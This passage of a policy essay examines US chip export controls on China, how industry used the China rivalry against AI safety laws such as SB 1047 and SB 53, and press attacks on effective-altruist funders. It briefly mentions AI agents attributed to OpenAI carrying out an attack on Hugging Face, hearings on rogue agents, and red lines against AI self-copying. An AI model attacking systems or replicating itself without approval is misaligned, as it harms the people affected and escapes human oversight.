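The controls give Beijing a reason to deal with Washington. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. On this view, the warm reception in Shenzhen was partly an attempt to prevent more controls. This made it useful for Beijing to be friendly to Trump but gave it no reason to accept limits on Chinese AI.

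Washington has traded away controls more than once, each time for something other than AI safety. When the administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations over rare earths. That October, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers, but none on AI risk.

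The H200 also gives the US little to bargain with. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders because it was developing competing chips. Chinese companies wanted the H200 more than Beijing did, but Beijing would have to make any promise about AI safety. It might value chipmaking equipment or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips more.

China has sometimes had the leverage. On 16 November, asked how hard to press Beijing, Trump told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a machine-compiled digest of news reports, relays claims that he had put off tougher chip limits. If those claims are true, the summits restrained American controls at least as much as the controls produced Chinese concessions.

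Each side also claims that the other entered talks out of weakness. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, who helped design the October 2022 controls, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit achieved little because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His argument implies that a longer American lead would bring better talks, but this is untested because the lead has stayed at around half a year.

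No American government has publicly offered to ease a chip control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety, so that trade is untested. The Biden administration refused to negotiate over chips in Geneva, and the Trump administration negotiated over them in return for other things.

### What limits Chinese safety researchers

The controls could also harm safety by cutting Chinese researchers off from foreign colleagues and money, though foreign money was scarce for other reasons. ChinaTalk concludes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", and that the main obstacles are Chinese laws. A graduate who worries about AI can find a career in San Francisco or London, but China has few paid jobs of this kind outside poorly funded doctoral study and state bodies.

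Two Chinese laws from 2016 matter most. The Charity Law places charities under Communist Party leadership and steers donors towards approved causes such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before the law, but came to receive that share from Chinese sources in the years after it.

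China's Overseas NGO Law took effect in January 2017, almost six years before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused the loss of foreign funding that followed the law. Lifting the controls wouldn't bring the money back either. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would be unlikely to let large foreign sums flow to Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk.

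Chinese donors haven't filled the gap. They gave charities about $21 billion in 2023, of which about $2.1 billion went to scientific research of all kinds. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists now spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, equal to 12 to 29 per cent of that research funding.

Most Chinese safety research therefore happens in state-backed institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research, and it builds its own models too. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Triolo saw presented in Paris, is a network of people employed elsewhere and has no staff or budget of its own. ChinaTalk values this work but thinks officials can't replace independent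 groups that pursue unpopular ideas before the state cares about them.

Chip controls probably limit this research less than they limit Chinese companies. University groups can study the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, and the November 2026 rule lets Chinese customers rent more compute abroad than most academic projects need. The controls may still keep researchers from running experiments at the scale of the largest models.

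American policy has done more direct damage to contact between researchers. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety with their organiser, the Safe AI Forum, which Open Philanthropy has funded. Chinese and Western scientists there agreed on red lines for AI, such as copying itself without human approval. A year later BIS put the academy on the Entity List, citing national security.

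The listing doesn't forbid meetings or the sharing of published research, and scientists held another of the dialogues in Shanghai in July 2025. But anyone sending the academy American goods, software or unpublished technical information needs a licence. The academy's staff take part in China's safety institute network, so American companies may need a licence to share unpublished testing software with some of the Chinese researchers best placed to use it.

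## How the China argument was used against safety rules in the US

American companies also used the rivalry with China to argue against rules for themselves. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said he could have two conversations about AI with the same official in Washington (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In the first, the official wanted to damage the technology companies. Once he mentioned China, the official wanted them to succeed and "beat the Chinese". Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that mentioning China could get anything done. The campaigns against safety rules were less successful than Sacks's remark suggests.

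### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and make sure they could shut a model down.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In an August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that this was the worst time for new burdens because Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models. It added that developers might move to other states or countries, including China. But the firm also wrote that a developer could escape the bill by leaving California, and a move to Texas, for example, would not help China.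 Most of the letter was about startups, legal liability and the US Constitution.

OpenAI opposed the bill for a different reason. It wanted the federal government to regulate the most capable models, and OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". It cited President Biden's executive order on AI and endorsed a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Congress never passed that bill, and President Trump revoked the order five months after OpenAI's letter.

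Senator Scott Wiener answered the security argument by citing support for SB 1047 from Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former defence official, according to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024). The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and Fortune (2024) credited Andreessen Horowitz with winning the fight.

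The China argument may have had little to do with the veto. Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill targeted the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also rejected a view close to OpenAI's, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. Newsom did worry about curtailing innovation, and he may have had reasons he did not publish, but his message is not direct evidence that fear of China led him to veto the bill.

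### Campaigns and comments in 2025

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads in 2025 about an AI race with China to oppose state regulation. Doug Kelly, its chief executive, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. In 2026, shortly after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI cooperation with two Chinese scientists, Kelly accused Chinese propagandists of trying to turn Americans against data centres and said that politicians who called for more regulation were walking into the trap.

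Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, reported that its first target was Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

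Companies made the same argument to the White House when it asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Nvidia, unlike safety advocates, opposed export controls on chips, calling them "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology.

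The July 2025 plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and discouraged state AI rules, as the companies had hoped. It also promised stronger enforcement of the chip controls, which Nvidia had not wanted. The companies' comments may have had little effect on the plan, because several of Trump's advisers came from the same companies and already agreed with them. David Sacks, for example, said DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can't have been Trump's reason.

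The plan may also have weakened the case for safety rules in China. Sacks of New America attended a conference in Shanghai that summer, where a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, about the race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails.

### Attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state rules also tried to get Congress to block them all at once. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, so the margin was wider than the actual opposition. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

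Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. The order couldn't repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

Some plans to override state laws would have kept safety rules. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan, proposed a federal law with requirements much like those in the state bills. Companies that object only to having different rules in each state could support his plan, but companies that want no rules could not.

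States kept passing laws throughout this period. In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, with votes from both parties. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). Newsom, who had asked a group of experts for recommendations after vetoing SB 1047, signed it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, the month of Trump's order, and Illinois passed a law too. In September 2026 the three sponsors of these laws, including Bores, asked AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up (Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

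Opponents still got part of what they wanted, because SB 53 left out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. Competition with China was one of several arguments that could have led to that compromise, along with the costs to startups and the threat to open-source developers.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tested the China argument with numbers in late 2025. He assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Ball's proposal.

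Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities. Alexander guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for similar work at a large company. He put the likely cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

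If training costs 2 per cent more and the budget stays the same, a company can buy 1/1.02 as much compute. The American compute advantage then falls from a factor of 10 to about 9.8, as Alexander said. If a factor of 10 is worth one to two years of lead, a factor of 1.02 is worth log(1.02)/log(10), or 0.86 per cent, of that. The rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip sales, using IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which projected how much compute each country would add in 2026 under different export policies. One scenario had large sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with half the performance at about half the price. The table converts both effects into time in the same way.

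| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | 10 to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules that add 10 per cent | 10 to 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten rules that add 10 per cent each | 10 to 3.9 | 5 to 10 months |
| Smuggling 4 per cent of American chips | 31 to 11.2 | 5 to 11 months |
| Selling B30As in large numbers | 11.2 to 1.7 | 10 to 20 months |

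By this arithmetic, large B30A sales would reduce the American lead about 95 times as much as the safety rules would. Alexander overstated the effect of the sales when he described them as cutting the advantage from 30 to 1.7, because 30 assumes that nobody evades the ban. The table starts from 11.2, which allows for smuggling. His starting figure of ten is also open to dispute, since IFP put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at only five. That hardly matters to his conclusion, because cutting a fivefold advantage by 2 per cent still leaves 4.9.

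The chip scenario did not happen, since Washington cleared only the older H200, and few had reached mainland China by July 2026. But smuggling may have been worse than IFP assumed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. That is far more than the earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 implied, though Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

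Alexander's weakest number is the cost of testing as a share of training. Spending $25 million on tests would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 25 per cent to the cost of a model at SB 1047's threshold of $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that startups routinely spent more than that. Smaller developers could probably run cheaper tests, but Alexander's estimate fits SB 53 best, because that law puts its main duties on the largest companies.

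Alexander also accepted that some rules could help China. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates, and let people appeal against its decisions. Alexander thinks China's strategy is to put slightly worse models to use faster, so rules that discourage ordinary users from adopting AI would hurt the United States where China competes hardest. Newsom's veto therefore looks odd as a response to China, because Newsom wanted rules that paid more attention to where people used AI.

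### Krishnan's objections

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought 1 to 2 per cent was the wrong way to measure the burden of safety rules. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by much more than that. He expects safety rules to do the same to AI companies by adding meetings and approvals and discouraging talented young researchers.

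In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander answered that he had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to cover this friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan replied that he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company could move, while Alexander was treating it as a tax.

If Krishnan is right and the rules delay every new American model by a month, that delay is five to ten times the loss Alexander calculated, but still much less than the loss from smuggling shown in the table. The US would probably lose less than a month of its lead, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would have to wait for them too. One of Krishnan's readers said that the leading companies already do almost everything the bills require. If so, the rules can't slow those companies much or make them much safer.

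SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in October an estimate based on Epoch AI's capabilities index still put China's lag at 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven since 2023. This is only weak evidence on whether safety rules shrink the US lead, because the law is mild and in its first year. Krishnan was also worried about later rules. He compared AI rules to those on banks after 2008 and airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which kept expanding once an agency was in charge of them. Alexander accepts that such a build-up could matter. In the third row of the table, ten rules of 10 per cent each would shorten the US lead by as much as smuggling.

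Krishnan also doubted that China would stay content to follow. DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence, and Beijing has moved money quickly into industries it considers strategic. Alexander replied that a government expecting superintelligence within five years wouldn't make its AI companies use worse Chinese chips. Beijing's handling of the H200 in 2026 supports his argument, though its policy could change.

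Krishnan then asked Anthropic's Claude to weigh 1,024 possible futures, built from four settings for each of five uncertainties, such as the difficulty of alignment and the speed of China's progress. He claimed only that the answer varied with the assumptions, not that the results were accurate. Alexander objected that counting futures might give a 2 per cent slowdown the same weight as human extinction. In his view, rules can be slightly wasteful in most futures and still be worth having because they prevent a catastrophe in a few.

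Despite this, the two agree on chip embargoes, the policy that affects the lead most. Krishnan thinks they are "probably good", even though they help Huawei. He wants people to judge safety rules one at a time and supports whistleblower protection, which SB 53 includes.

### Whether safety-funded research helped the argument

The industry didn't need safety-funded research to make its case against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg was citing competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, before CSET opened. Andreessen Horowitz took its evidence that Chinese companies were catching up from a *New York Times* article, and OpenAI's letter cited no research on China. Helen Toner of CSET disputed the industry's claim in 2023.

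The research could have helped the industry indirectly. People who defended chip controls as a way for democracies to win the contest over AI made it easier for companies to argue that safety rules would make democracies lose. OpenAI's 2025 comments about how democratic AI could prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version resemble Dario Amodei's 2024 argument for keeping chips from rivals. Once safety advocates agree that keeping the lead is very important, they have to show that each rule they propose would reduce it only slightly.

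But safety advocates drew their best reply from the same research. Alexander could say that anyone serious about China should worry about chips before safety tests, and point out that Sacks opposed safety rules while working to loosen the chip controls. Safety advocates also gained some unusual allies on chips. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, published in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Michael Sobolik, a China hawk at the conservative Hudson Institute, who also opposed the sale.

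That alliance has helped chip bills, but there is little sign that it has won votes for safety rules. Much of the opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws came from governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups. Alexander's reply also gets weaker with time, because he expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and thinks worries about safety rules helping China could then become relevant. For now, the research has probably weakened the industry's argument slightly, because companies already had that argument and safety advocates gained an answer to it.

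### What voters and senators think when reminded of China

Voters seem to want AI rules even when pollsters mention China. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found in autumn 2026 that large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action on AI "even when primed about risk from China", according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Shor gave no percentages for that question in his summary, and voters' answers can depend heavily on how a pollster describes the risk. He also polled soon after the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation, when concern about AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year.

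In the same polling, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. A politician could therefore vote against AI rules without losing many supporters, so companies could use campaign money to defeat rules that voters support in polls.

Senators also discussed China at a hearing that autumn on rogue AI agents. One sympathetic viewer, whose account Mowshowitz published, reported that the senators worried about falling behind China but all wanted new legislation and stricter liability for AI developers, even if development slowed. This is one person's impression of one hearing, and the senators hadn't yet had to vote on a bill. They also disagreed about China. One argued that its government would never let AI systems get out of control, so there wasn't really a race,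 while another said that China "isn't concerned with human life".

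## What press scrutiny of effective-altruist influence found, and what it cost

In October 2023, a year after the first chip controls, reporters began to investigate how Open Philanthropy's money influenced Washington. The critics they interviewed complained that the network made lawmakers worry about an AI apocalypse and neglect the harms AI was already causing, but said little about China. Three years later, Trump administration officials accused the same network of putting the United States at risk of falling behind China.

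### Politico and the Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical skills and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government.

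Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, led the Senate's work on AI. His three closest allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. Politico asked six offices about their fellows.

| Office | Fellow's field | The office's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on his plan to license AI developers |
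| Senator Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior staff supervise the fellow |
| Senator Rounds (Republican) | AI | None |
| Senator Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| House Science Committee | AI | Policy staff direct the fellow's work |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, then joined the staff |

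The Commerce Committee's reply is some evidence that the donors did not direct the fellows' work. The CHIPS and Science Act subsidises American chip factories, and by 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, weakly opposed such subsidies.

Politico had good evidence of who paid the fellows and where they worked, but much less evidence of what they did there. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives. Politico did not identify any bill passage written by a fellow.

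The claims about harm came from critics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licences for advanced AI would protect the largest companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress might regulate AI only once before it lost interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest when fellows worked on subjects in which their funders had a stake.

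The funders had a stake. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz replied that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most capable models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller competitors.

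Later events partly support Levine. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, though it still wanted federal rules. The claim about present harms is harder to test. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024, so fear of catastrophe did not stop every legislature from addressing such harms.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon and had earlier helped launch CSET, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Still, advertising for people with a certain interest reduces the need to screen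 for it.

Zwetsloot gave a longer answer in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that fellows and host offices choose each other after about ten weeks of part-time training and decide together what the fellow works on. Horizon refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce specific policies. He described Open Philanthropy as one donor among several.

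Horizon had other donors but hardly depended on them. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That gift could have covered more than four years of spending at that rate. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy.

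### Fortune, Semafor and the stories about RAND

Four days after Politico's article, the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Politico's evidence didn't support a claim that strong, because Politico had found many of the fellows' jobs on Horizon's own website. The best argument that the influence was covert came from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon hid the original donor, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby supplying Congress with foreign policy experts through a separate foundation.

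Lazzaro also reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. Her newsletter carried a separate item on Washington's plan to tighten the chip controls, without connecting the two stories.

In Semafor on 20 October, Matsakis reported that the AI Policy Institute, a newer organisation with anonymous donors from technology and finance, had already met two dozen lawmakers. Its founder had helped organise effective altruist student groups but began to distance himself from the movement after FTX collapsed. The founder of another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it himself. Both groups worried about advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy's grantees did, but did not necessarily have the same funder.

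Matsakis was the only one of the three October writers to mention that some of the groups wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. She also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with CNAS. Neither organisation replied to her.

RAND had more direct contact with lawmakers. In April 2023, the month of RAND's first AI grant from Open Philanthropy, its researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers to several people at another donor network. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico, explaining that the proposal was not yet final, and said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. The email is good evidence that a researcher at a funded institution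 privately promoted a specific law, but the timing alone doesn't show that he did so because of the grant.

In December Politico reported that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, most of it for biosecurity work. A RAND spokesperson said RAND's part in the order was to make initial recommendations for some provisions.

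At an internal meeting in October 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, said its analyses had "informed new export controls" as well as the coming executive order, according to the Washington Examiner. His remark is better evidence of influence on chip policy than anything in the October 2023 articles, because he led the institution and spoke in the month BIS revised its rules. But leaders tend to speak well of their own institution's work. RAND also does a great deal of publicly funded research for the government, so the remark doesn't show that the safety donors paid for those analyses.

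Politico investigated technology companies as well as the safety donors. Early that December it reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were also paying for congressional staff who worked on AI.

### How the right took up the attack

For the first few months, complaints about hostility to China came mainly from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the network's think tanks of pushing "a hawkish anti-China agenda", a few months after the magazine first blamed longtermists for the chip controls. Conservatives instead complained that the movement wanted the government to control the AI industry.

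The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (April 2024) attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It described a wider "infiltration" of federal agencies by effective altruists. It also alleged "pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to help elect him. The meeting and the donations don't by themselves show that Moskovitz received anything in return.

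Congressional Republicans then used the press reports in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter cited Politico and said RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the executive order, which it argued would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Raji had made the complaint about protecting established companies a year earlier, but had wanted lawmakers to do more about bias, whereas the letter called the government's safety standards "woke".

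Senator Ted Cruz sent federal agencies a series of letters that year about privately funded AI fellows, whom he suspected of serving their organisations' donors, naming Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported his letters but cautioned that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

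In 2025, the conservative case against effective-altruist influence came to include chip policy. The Washington Examiner noticed that Horizon credited two fellows on its website with work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at BIS. Both later received offers to stay in government. Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had also hosted a fellow. While the fellow was there, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and Banks later introduced the Gain AI Act.

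The House Foreign Affairs fellow is the clearest documented link between Horizon and chip policy, since Horizon said she had supported export controls. The case about Banks is weaker because his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and many Republicans already wanted tighter controls. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

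James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative advocacy group, made nearly the opposite charge in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion article for the Daily Caller News Foundation. He argued that licences and other safety rules would slow American companies while China surged ahead. He did not mention the movement's support for chip controls, which is hard to reconcile with wanting China to win. He also stated as fact that Blumenthal's licensing plan was the "brainchild" of the fellow in his office, though Blumenthal's spokesperson had declined to say whether the fellow was working on it.

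The donors' position drew both attacks because many safety advocates want to restrain AI development in the United States and keep chips from China. Jacobin objected to the restrictions on China, and Erwin objected to the restraint on American companies.

### The 2026 campaign

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism within days of 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most powerful models. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would make the United States less competitive. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the administration argued the movement's view of AI safety could leave the country behind China. Trump called the danger of an AI takeover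 a hoax.

Some officials were also thinking of a quarrel with Anthropic. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Yáñez-Richards, writing for the Spanish news agency EFE, quoted Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, comparing the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He thought both let a small enlightened group restrict everyone else for their own good.

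That month a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House had written it. AFP later called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, did once run Open Philanthropy, but both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

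The Stanford Review, a student publication, went further that autumn and alleged a premeditated campaign to win public support for a slowdown. It traced the funders, former employers and friendships of people who had responded to the Hugging Face attack, including the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated it and the organisers of an open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed. It also noted that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online.

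Many of the ties are real, but they are weak evidence of a plan. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, so a reporter would find similar ties in almost any group of safety researchers. The interview shows that Coxon had arranged press coverage in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. OpenAI itself had reported that its agents were responsible for the attack.

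### What the attacks cost the donors and think tanks

The clearest damage was to effective altruism's reputation. Anthropic's leaders and the founder of the AI Policy Institute had all distanced themselves from the movement before the 2026 campaign. But FTX's collapse, almost a year before Politico's first article, explains much of this. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement was growing again and that the scrutiny had made people curious about it. He pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. His job is to promote the movement, but his claim is at least some evidence that people were still attending its events.

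RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology do not seem to have treated Open Philanthropy as an embarrassment. Lawmakers criticised RAND more than any other think tank, but it kept accepting the donors' money. The donors gave it $10.5 million in the month of Politico's first story. Open Philanthropy lists another $2.5 million in 2024, and more followed in 2025. That year, the Institute for Security and Technology named Open Philanthropy in the headline announcing its project on chip controls.

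The coverage doesn't seem to have made the grants to RAND easier to examine. Good Ventures gave no breakdown of its October 2023 or May 2025 gifts. This evidence covers only one recipient, and funders may have disclosed more elsewhere. But Politico's question about how much donor money paid for which work at RAND was no easier to answer two years later.

Some lawmakers became more suspicious. Besides the letters from Cruz and to Matheny, Politico reported in December 2023 that Congress had warned a federal science agency about an AI grant to RAND. Others kept working with the network. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too, according to the Washington Examiner. These totals don't show whether placements slowed after 2023. An office that turned down a fellow,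 or a committee that chose a different witness, would leave no public record. A better test would be to count how often CSET and RAND staff testified before and after October 2023, and compare that with think tanks that had no safety funding.

In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign, days after he began to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. On that account, he lost the job more because of the feud than because of Open Philanthropy's grants.

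Officials kept discussing the risks despite the attacks. When Trump was dismissing the risks in September, his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and other senior officials had been meeting almost daily to consider safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. They were also talking to Anthropic. Sacks, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg were urging light regulation, and they seemed to be winning. Each had a business interest in the outcome, so they would probably have opposed new rules regardless of who funded the research behind those rules.

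A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation probably account for most of any increase.

### Whether security work protected the safety field

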